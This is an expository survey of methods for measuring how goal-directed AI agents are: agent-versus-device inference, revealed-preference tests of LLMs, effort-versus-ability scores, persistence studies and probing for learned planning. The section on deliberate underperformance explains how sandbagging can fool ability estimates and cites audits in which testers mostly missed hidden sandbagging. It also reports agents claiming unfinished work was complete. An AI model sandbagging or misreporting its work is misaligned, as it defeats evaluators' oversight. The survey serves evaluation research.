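Orseau and colleagues tried this in a grid world with walls and four colored balloons. An agent wants one of the balloons, each with a prior probability of 1/4, and makes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$. A device's move depends only on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. These combine into 24 possible situations, each with its own probabilities for the four moves. The priors over $\varepsilon$ and over the devices' move probabilities are uniform.

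Averaging over $\varepsilon$ keeps the comparison fair to imperfect agents. If there is one best move at every step and the system makes it all $T$ times, the average probability under the right goal is

$$\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^T\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{T+1}.$$

For 30 perfect moves this is 1/31, whereas choosing uniformly at random among four moves would have about a one in a billion billion chance of producing the same path.

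The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

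The results match intuition. Random movement is hard to explain as either an agent or a device, and the method gives it an 8% chance of being an agent. Another path went toward one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The method classified it as a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, which made the result strongly favor an agent.

In this model, $\varepsilon$, the rate at which the agent fails to make a best move, is a better indicator of optimization strength than the probability of being an agent. That probability does not measure strength, because longer paths can supply more evidence of an agent even if the agent pursues its goal less efficiently. The odds in favor of an agent are about 940 to 1 for the direct path to the magenta balloon and about 98,000 to 1 for the wasteful path to the blue one.

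The list of four balloons rules out contrived goals by hand. Orseau and colleagues suggest a more general test that includes every goal a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. A goal that restates a long record of behavior then gets very little weight, because it takes about as long to write down as the record itself. But a general list of devices includes programs that contain a planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding a fixed amount of program length. The evidence for an agent can never exceed the penalty for that extra length. Penalizing slow programs reduces this problem, but the penalty counts the computing time that devices use for planning and not the time that agents use, so everything may look like an agent. The proposed remedy is to double the length penalty on goals. With very broad classes of goals and devices,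 the result therefore depends partly on corrections that the evaluator chooses.

### Policies that suit many sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't look for the agent's goal at all. They ask whether its policy is the kind that optimizing tends to produce. They generate policies in three ways:

- Pick a policy uniformly at random.
- Pick a random reward for every state or transition, then find a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it.
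- Do the same with a sparse reward, which is zero or close to it except at a limited number of states or transitions.

Sparseness stands in for simplicity, since a sparse reward takes fewer numbers to specify. It also tends to call for looking further ahead, because most steps bring no reward of their own. The score of a policy is a ratio, such as

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{sparse reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}.$$

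Nobody can list all possible rewards, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier on equal numbers of policies from two of the methods to predict which method produced each policy. If the classifier gives a policy a probability $p$ of coming from the more goal-directed method, Bayes' rule gives $G=p/(1-p)$, so a policy with $p=0.9$ has $G=9$.

This ratio can't distinguish the habit agent from the maximizer. A random reward is equally likely to favor any of the eight suppliers, so always choosing the same one scores exactly 1, whichever supplier it is. The ratio is informative only when earlier decisions affect later ones, because some sequences of moves are then useful for many goals and others for very few.

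Xu and Rivera tested the idea on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always choose to stay put. The best clue that a policy came from optimizing a reward was that it rarely stayed put, and the next best was that it went to states from which it could reach many others. Earlier theory links both behaviors to seeking power, so the measure detects something relevant to safety. However, an agent with a strong preference for staying put would score low.

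They also adapted the method to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Instead of varying rewards, they varied the training signal by training models to predict either every token of a text or a few random ones. A classifier learned to distinguish the resulting models by their internal activations on one set of mathematics problems. On models trained with a different problem set, it correctly ranked one-token training as the sparsest, followed by ten-token training and then full training. This shows that the training signal leaves a recognizable trace in the activations, but it is much weaker evidence about goals, because predicting one token of a worked solution doesn't obviously give a model more of a goal than predicting all of them.

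Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such classifiers can find goals, because very different internal states can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given a network's raw weights identified its task no better than chance. This doesn't directly conflict with Xu and Rivera's result, because Xu and Rivera used activations instead of weights and tested a different distinction.

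### Consistency without a named goal

Economists have long tested whether people's purchases fit any sensible goal, without asking what the goal is. Suppose a purchasing program has $10 to spend on paper and toner each day. On Monday, paper costs $1 a unit and toner costs $2, and the program buys 2 units of paper and 4 of toner. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys 4 units of paper and 2 of toner.

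On Monday, Tuesday's basket would have cost only 8, but the program chose Monday's basket, which suggests that it prefers Monday's. On Tuesday, Monday's basket would have cost 8, but the program chose Tuesday's. No goal for which more of each product is better can explain both choices.

The general rule is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If a chain of choices reveals that one basket is at least as good as another, the buyer must not have chosen the second basket when the first was strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem states that purchases obey GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function that increases with each product explains them all. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses that GARP is therefore both necessary and sufficient. If an AI system's choices pass, no further test of the same choices could show them to be inconsistent with maximizing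 such a utility function.

Afriat's efficiency index turns the rule into a score. A basket counts as a rejected alternative only if it cost at most a fraction $e$ of the budget, and the index is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. Both rejected baskets in the example cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8. If the program had bought 4 units of paper and 3 of toner on Monday, and 3 of paper and 4 of toner on Tuesday, each basket would have cost 11 on the other day. Neither choice would reveal a preference between the baskets, and the index would be 1.

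Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected basket costs exactly the whole budget. Drawing the prices at random avoids this. A test with few budgets is also easy to pass. If a program spent a uniformly random share of its money on paper each day, its choices on these two budgets would contradict each other only one time in nine.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo sets of 25 such tasks, in which it divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. The pair of goods was either two risky assets, a payment now and one in a month, a payment to itself and one to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. By Andrews's account, the average index was above 0.997 for all four pairs. The model was more consistent than the people who did the same tasks.

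However, the model's consistency dropped significantly when Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit of a good instead of units per point, even though the budgets were the same. It also dropped when the model had to choose from a list of 11 baskets. A high index for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence of a stable goal behind all of the model's choices.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) later applied the index to moral questions by having models answer the same survey repeatedly with different, overlapping sets of permitted answers. Andrews also cites Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals that nobody gave them, and Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations but fewer in models that reason for longer.

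As with the habit agent, consistency doesn't imply strong optimization, since a program that always spends its whole budget on paper has a perfect index. The index also depends on an assumption about goals. Afriat's theorem has to assume that the agent wants more of each product, because an agent that didn't care what it bought could buy anything without contradicting itself. An evaluator can still use the index as a sign that an agent has some stable preference, which is a reason to find out what that preference is.

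### Systematic and random errors

A related approach looks at an agent's mistakes. An agent that strongly pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a confused agent should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

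Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the target, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 when every mistake is the same and 1 when the mistakes have no common direction.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because even on the same question, answers that followed longer-than-usual reasoning were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. They tended to be less coherent on the hardest questions, but that trend was noisy.

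Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer step by step. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Based on their experiments, the researchers predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

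That prediction goes further than the measurements, because bias is defined only relative to a known target. Every task used for the incoherence scores had a correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a badly specified training objective could make bias dominate as models improve. For open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied. A model with a hidden goal might give many different answers that all serve it, so variation alone doesn't rule out a hidden goal.

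An agent can also be a strong optimizer when variance makes up a large share of its error. If the target is savings of 7 units and we use squared error, the habit agent's error of 16 is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The random agent has a squared bias of 12.25 and a variance of 5.25, so its incoherence is 0.3. The top-two agent optimizes hardest of the three but has the highest incoherence, 0.5, because its squared bias and variance are both 0.25. Once an agent has almost reached its target, the little error that remains may well be random.

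### Goals and irrationality can trade places

The most serious objection to inferring goals from behavior is that an observer must also infer the agent's competence. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a pair $(p,R)$, a planner $p$ and a reward $R$. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

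For every policy and every reward there is a planner that connects them, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. At least four pairs explain the maximizer's purchases equally well:

- It wants to save money and plans perfectly.
- It wants to waste money and always does the opposite of what would achieve that.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- It wants to buy from the supplier it buys from, and plans perfectly.

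More observation doesn't help, because the argument holds even if the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in every situation it could meet.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior is not enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, a reward and a planner, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair determines the agent's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into the pair "wants nothing, follows this rule", so this empty explanation is never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so "wants to waste money and gets everything backward" is about as simple as "wants to save money and plans well".

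They also argue that, at least for human behavior, the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify each of a person's biases and how strong it is. They offer this last step as a conjecture supported by examples. For a simple artificial agent, the reasonable explanation might be short, but the problem of the reversed pair would remain.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that no observation can supply, which they call normative assumptions. Every measure in this section relies on some. MEG assumes that an agent is as random as its level of success allows. Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent makes a best move except for errors at a fixed rate. These assumptions allow both methods to give definite answers, but the answers may be wrong if the assumptions are.

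Non-identifiability is a more serious problem for explaining or forecasting an agent's behavior than for measuring it. The maximizer saves 7 units under all four explanations, so its optimization strength for saving money is the same under each. But its behavior after a change to its planner would depend on which explanation is true. If further training corrected faulty planning, an agent that wanted to save money would keep saving it, while one that wanted to waste money would start wasting it.

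### Scores that depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard question whether we can distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it, and the same doubt applies to these scores. The top-two agent scores 1.62 bits for "save as much as possible" and 2 bits for "save at least 6 units", and we can't tell from its choices which description is true.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG treats the agent as the only decision-maker in its environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, one mouse may move away from it as a bluff, and an observer can't judge that move without modeling what each mouse expects of the other. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit for agents that negotiate with people or other programs. Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations and study how goal-directed behavior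 arises there, without assuming that a goal inside the agent causes it.

They accept that these scores may be useful heuristics if researchers state the assumptions clearly and apply the methods in suitable settings. Orseau and colleagues would probably agree, since they call their own result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's prior knowledge.

A score relative to a stated class of goals can still be informative, as can a score for a single stated goal. In the class of goals for which saving more is never worse, the maximizer scores 3 bits and the habit agent 0.68, whatever either agent's actual goal is. A weak optimizer has to stay below the limit for every goal of concern, so the maximum score over the class is the right quantity to check, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide which goal in the class is the agent's own.

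The evaluator does need an upper bound on that maximum, since the search gives only a lower one. The agent's KL divergence from random choice provides one, as it did for Garrabrant's measure. In the supplier example, this divergence equals the agent's score when any goal is allowed. The top-two agent's score for the class of goals that favor saving can't exceed 2 bits, even if a search finds only the goal that gives it a score of 1.62 bits. But for the habit agent the bound is 3 bits, more than four times its actual score for the class. The bound is loosest for agents that behave predictably without pursuing any of the listed goals, so it can't show that an agent acting only from habit has a low score.

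## Telling low effort from low ability

An agent can get a low score on any of these measures because it can't do better, or because it could but doesn't try. The agent that always takes the supplier saving 5 units gets the same score whether it can't use the two better suppliers or stops looking early.

For safety, the reason matters more than the score. Weakness that comes from low ability disappears when the agent gets a better model or better tools. Weakness that comes from low effort can survive those upgrades, but it may vanish when something changes the agent's motivation, such as a new prompt or another round of training. ("Motivation" here means whatever makes an agent use more or less of its ability. It doesn't imply that the agent feels anything.)

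### Performance as a share of ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{V_{\text{agent}}-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{random}}}.$$

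Capability-conditioned goal-directedness is $(V_{\text{agent}} - V_{\text{random}})/(V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}})$, where $V_{\text{agent}}$ is the average total reward the agent earns on the task, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average for choosing every action uniformly at random, and $V_{\text{best}}$ is the highest average an agent with the same ability could reach. The score is 1 for an agent that makes full use of its ability, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that does worse. A score above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated the agent's ability.

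The top-two agent saves 6.5 units on average, and random choice saves 3.5. If the agent can tell the best supplier from the second best, it could save 7, so its score is $(6.5-3.5)/(7-3.5)=0.86$. If it can't tell them apart, 6.5 is the most it can expect to save, so its score is 1. The agent that always saves 5 scores 0.43 if it could have used any supplier, and 1 if it couldn't have used the two better ones.

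A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that an agent is strong. An agent that can save at most 5 units and does its best gains 1.5 units over random choice. An agent that could save 7 units but makes only half its possible gain still gains more, 1.75 units. An evaluator who wants to enforce a limit needs to know the agent's ability as well as the share of its possible gain that it achieves.

For agents of equal ability, the formula is also the gain in expected utility, expressed in a different unit. The six conditions of mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel lead to the same form. Like the standard-deviation score, it therefore differs little between extreme and milder selection. In the example with a million suppliers, an agent that could find the best one but picks at random from the top 1% scores 0.99.

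### Building towers from blocks

The hard part is estimating the best an agent could do. Everitt and colleagues break a task into subtasks, test the model on each one separately, and calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each subtask as well as it did in those tests.

They used Blocksworld, a text environment in which a model measures, lifts and stacks blocks by typing commands. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. Measuring a block returns its height with random noise, which has a standard deviation of 10% of the true height, and the model may measure as often as it likes. There were four main tasks:

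| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same puzzle and build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action turns into a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia |
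| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights |

For Information Gathering, the only subtask is to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues record the model's errors and sample from them to simulate its choices. Suppose three blocks are 10, 8 and 7 cm tall, and the sampled errors are −0.6, −0.4 and +0.8. The simulated model then estimates heights of 9.4, 7.6 and 7.8 cm, so it stacks the first and third blocks into a 17 cm tower, when 18 cm was possible. Repeating this 10,000 times gives the average height within the model's ability. If that average is 17.7 cm, random pairs average 16.7 cm and the model's real towers average 17.2 cm, the model's score is 0.5.

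The simulation for the two-tower puzzle needs more steps. One test counts how many arrangements the model can produce, and the simulation generates that many at random. It adds the model's typical errors in calculating tower heights, picks the arrangement that looks best, and moves blocks between the towers to match the model's typical mistakes in choosing. For tasks that involve building, it also adds the mistakes the model makes when told exactly what to build.

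Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models, all now old, ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each task and subtask was run 30 times at each size (three, four and five blocks). The researchers also tried reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

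Most models fell short of their estimated ability on at least some tasks. The shortfall was clearest when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took no more and built towers that were not the best possible.

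Some of the results support treating the score as distinct from performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high scores there because they built about as well in the full task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

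The size of the shortfall depends on the model. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that the test is mostly saturated. If so, the test can't show whether newer models use more of their ability than Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 did. The post adds that the method works only if a task divides cleanly into parts and performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole.

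### How good is the estimate of ability?

The lower scores could instead come from models getting worse as the conversation gets longer. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation that was at least as long as the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length isn't the main cause, although it did lower Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance in some settings.

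A model could also fail because it lacks the planning ability to see how the parts fit together. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right idea, but in the tower puzzles some needed a hint to reliably understand that their first arrangement might not be the best.

The subtask scores are a more serious problem, because they depend on effort too. For a 10 cm block, the typical error is 1 cm for a single measurement, 0.5 cm for the average of four, and 0.1 cm for the average of a hundred. Since the number of measurements is unlimited, any model that can calculate an average could estimate heights almost perfectly. Yet in one of the study's transcripts, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three measurements, averaged them and stopped.

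The height test therefore measures how hard a model tries on a short task. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. If a model holds back on both, its estimated ability is too low and its score is too high. A score of 1 may then mean only that the model tries as hard on the long task as on the short one. An alternative is to look inside the network for what the agent knows. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does this by decoding a rough map of the grid from the agent's internal activity.

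Even a correct low score measures only how hard the model optimizes for the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that optimizes strongly for brevity will skip measurements. Its apparent low effort at stacking blocks could therefore result from strong optimization for a different goal.

### Persistence

Another way to measure effort is to see how long an agent keeps going. Psychologists do this with people by requiring more work for each further reward and recording when they stop. The height test is similar because each measurement improves the estimate less than the one before. For a 10 cm block, the second measurement cuts the typical error by 0.29 cm and the tenth by less than 0.02 cm. The models ranked much the same by median number of measurements as by goal-directedness score, except for Gemini 1.5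 Flash. Everitt and colleagues used the median because weaker models sometimes got stuck measuring the same block over and over, which is not a sign of determination.

They also had models build a tower from 15 blocks and made it fall once it reached a certain height. The model could then rebuild it or give up. The average height again ranked the models in roughly the same order as the main score, this time except for the Gemini models.

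*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence in seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 36 research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of runs the agent chose to stop early, at a median of 32% of the budget. To estimate what the agents lost by stopping, the researchers found other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but were still working. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. On a second set of tasks, in software engineering, the gain was 7.2 points.

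This comparison avoids the problem with subtasks, because the evidence of what a model could have done comes from the same model on the same task. It still doesn't prove low effort, because many of the agents may have misjudged whether they were done. In about 87% of the voluntary stops on the research tasks, the agent claimed the work was complete.

Models can also rank in opposite orders on persistence and skill. Of the seven models, the two that stopped earliest gained the least per hour of budget but the most per hour worked, so an evaluator who saw only their final scores might wrongly call them weak. Making up for early stopping is easy and requires changing only the software around the model. Zheng and colleagues calculated from the recorded runs that starting a new run whenever the agent quit would raise the average score on the research tasks by 4.4 points within the same budget.

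In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out low ability by making each unit of work easy. An agent had to find a set number of matching items, from 10 to 100, in a code repository. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, completed many of the 50-item tasks but only three of the nine 100-item tasks. Adding a checklist to the prompt didn't help.

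Cai and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in two simpler setups, which let them test whether the agents had lost interest. It reached the target in 31% of tasks in one setup and 17% in the other. Software that prevented it from finishing early raised these figures to 47% and 22%. When the software also tracked which items the agent had submitted and which pages it had searched, they rose to 69% and 78%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from poor record-keeping, which is a matter of ability.

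*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests a case like the fallen tower, using tools that fail at random 15% of the time. GPT-5.4 retried a failed action at some point in 58.6% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 59.4%, while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B never retried immediately. When the tools also changed what they did, GPT-5.4's rate fell to 43.6%, probably because it could no longer tell a random failure from a permanent change. Here too, an agent that seems to have given up may be confused.

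Persistence also doesn't show that an agent is pursuing its goal. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. When asked about each result, the agents called it useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most of them kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions, and it answered only one of those questions when left to itself. When the researchers made it answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right.

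Telling smaller models how many steps they had didn't make them respond to the evidence. They mostly answered on the last step allowed, and when Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget from 8 steps to 16, the answers moved to the new last step with no gain in accuracy. Measuring determination by step count would therefore have made these agents seem twice as determined. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent tested that based its stopping even partly on the evidence without prompting. *Termination Lag* (2026) finds that coding agents can also persist too long, often having a correct fix well before they stop.

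A persistence test is therefore most informative when the evaluator checks whether the extra work helps, and whether the agent stops once it doesn't.

### Changing the motivation

If an agent is holding back, encouragement might make it try harder. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". On Information Gathering, the encouraging prompt raised performance and the discouraging one lowered it, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model performed far below its estimated ability.

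In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried ten such prompts on five models, using more than 1,300 tasks. The models were again older ones, such as GPT-4o. Another language model graded the answers for quality and apparent effort. Prompts that called the task pointless or hopeless reliably lowered both. Encouragement, rewards and threats had mixed effects that varied by model, and raised effort more than quality. For four of the five models, threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a gain.

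These results are not very surprising, because the discouraging prompts come close to telling the model not to try, and a model that follows instructions will comply. Given the asymmetry, an evaluator could underestimate a capable model by using a careless prompt, or by assuming that a model has no ability in reserve because encouragement doesn't improve its performance. Nahum and colleagues suggest that some apparent limits of language models may reflect low effort rather than low ability.

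Effort is now also a setting that users choose. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that higher effort often fails on tasks that lower effort solved, even when it raises accuracy overall, so the highest setting does not always reveal a model's full ability. On easy tasks that every setting solved, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. To measure what a model can do, an evaluator should try several settings and keep the best result on each task. To measure how hard it will optimize in use, the evaluator has to test it at the setting its users will choose, and test it again if they change that setting.

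### Deliberate underperformance

All these estimates assume that the agent isn't trying to look less able than it is. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, defeats subtask estimates in particular because they use the agent's own test results to define its ability. Suppose the agent that always saves 5 units can use all eight suppliers but hides this when an evaluator tests it on the two better ones. The evaluator sets its ability at 5 and gives it a score of 1, so it appears to be doing its best when its true score is 0.43.

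Underperformance is easier to notice when it is inconsistent, because holding back equally on the full task and the subtasks doesn't change the ratio. An agent that holds back only on the full task gets an unexpectedly low score, which *GDM paper* suggests treating as a warning sign. An agent that holds back only on the subtasks may score above 1.

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. One method is to ask questions with two possible answers. Someone who doesn't know the answers will get about half of them right by guessing. On 100 questions, guessing produces 35 or fewer correct answers only about 0.2% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Even people who are faking rarely score below chance, however, so a score at or above chance doesn't rule out faking.

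Cacioli (2026) tried this in *Below-Chance Blindness* on three small language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The test used 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so guessing would get 10% right. When the prompt told the models to underperform deliberately, accuracy stayed above chance in all 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest was 15.6%.

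Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it, but by favoring certain positions in the list rather than by avoiding correct answers. It chose the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time. On physics questions where the fifth option was correct, its accuracy rose 33 percentage points, although it was supposed to do badly.

Qwen and Phi knew enough to avoid correct answers in most subjects. When Cacioli told them to pick the answer least likely to be correct, their accuracy in those subjects fell well below chance, to as low as 2.4%. A general instruction to do badly didn't lead them to avoid correct answers in this way. Larger models may behave differently.

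Llama's fixed preference is like the habit agent's, which scores −0.14 on Everitt and colleagues' formula because its one supplier happens to be worse than average. A habit can push a score below chance even if the agent doesn't know the right answer. Shuffling the options for each question removes this problem because a preference for one position then gets about 10% right. Shuffling doesn't help with agents that underperform while staying above chance.

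Other ways of detecting low effort have not been reliable so far. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave testers five models, some of which secretly underperformed. The testers classified one model correctly, and two once they could also train the models.

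## Looking for search and planning inside the network

Two agents can behave alike in every test for different reasons. For example, the agent that always takes the supplier saving 5 units may or may not have worked out that another supplier saves 7. If it has, its network should contain some trace of that result when it places the order, and an evaluator who found the trace would know that the agent was holding back. The evaluator might also find a plan that extends past the end of the test, or a search that the test didn't require.

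### Probing and intervention

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers. The numbers that each layer computes are its activations. Probing means training a small classifier to predict something from those numbers, such as the agent's next move. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer $k$ a score

$$\ell_k = w_k\cdot g,$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights learned from examples.

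If a probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. A large probe may also compute the answer itself, so researchers keep probes small and compare them with probes trained only on the network's input.

To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and check whether the actions change. They can add $w_k$ to $g$, which raises the score for $k$ by $|w_k|^2$. They can also set some activations to zero, or copy in activations from a run on a different input (activation patching). If writing "go left" into the activations makes the agent go left, those activations influence its choice.

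An edit can also break the network. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that adding a fixed multiple of a probe's weights made their agent move at random, so they instead made the smallest change that pushed the probe's score past a threshold. Negative results are hard to interpret with either method, because the plan may be in a place or form that nobody checked.

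### Plans in a Sokoban network

The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in search or model of the game. At each step, the network runs the board through its three layers three times and then moves.

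They define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, and their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

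The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. Making the agent stand still for five steps gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, after which the decoded plans better predicted its later actions.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, then edited the agent's activations to erase the short route and mark the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. When the choice was how to push a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which a plan changed for the better.

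Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguish a plan, a sequence of intended actions, from a search, which considers many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Their results also show why probing isn't enough. One probe predicted which box the agent would move next with an F1 score of 74% (F1 combines how many predictions are right with how many cases the probe catches), but editing the activations along that probe's direction had the intended effect only 5.5% of the time. For the directions in which boxes would move, the F1 score was 86% and edits worked 44% of the time. The researchers never found several plans represented at once, or any values for choosing between plans. They considered it proven that the agent has a plan, but said their probes gave very little evidence of search.

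Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store the plan. Erasing what those channels carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Learned weights extend each route one square at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that an alternative can form. When routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

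This looks more like search than anything in the 2024 study, although the competition is between pieces of routes, not complete plans. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the plan predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't.

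Each puzzle has a best line of at least three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The researchers patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from a square that wasn't part of the line or the alteration averaged 0.55. A small probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

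Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this behavior varies greatly from position to position.

### Rhymes in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, such as one whose first line ends in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". They found that patterns standing for candidate rhymes were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. They had expected it to write that line word by word, with little forethought. Suppressing those patterns and injecting another word changed how the line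 ended, but only when the researchers made the edit at the line break.

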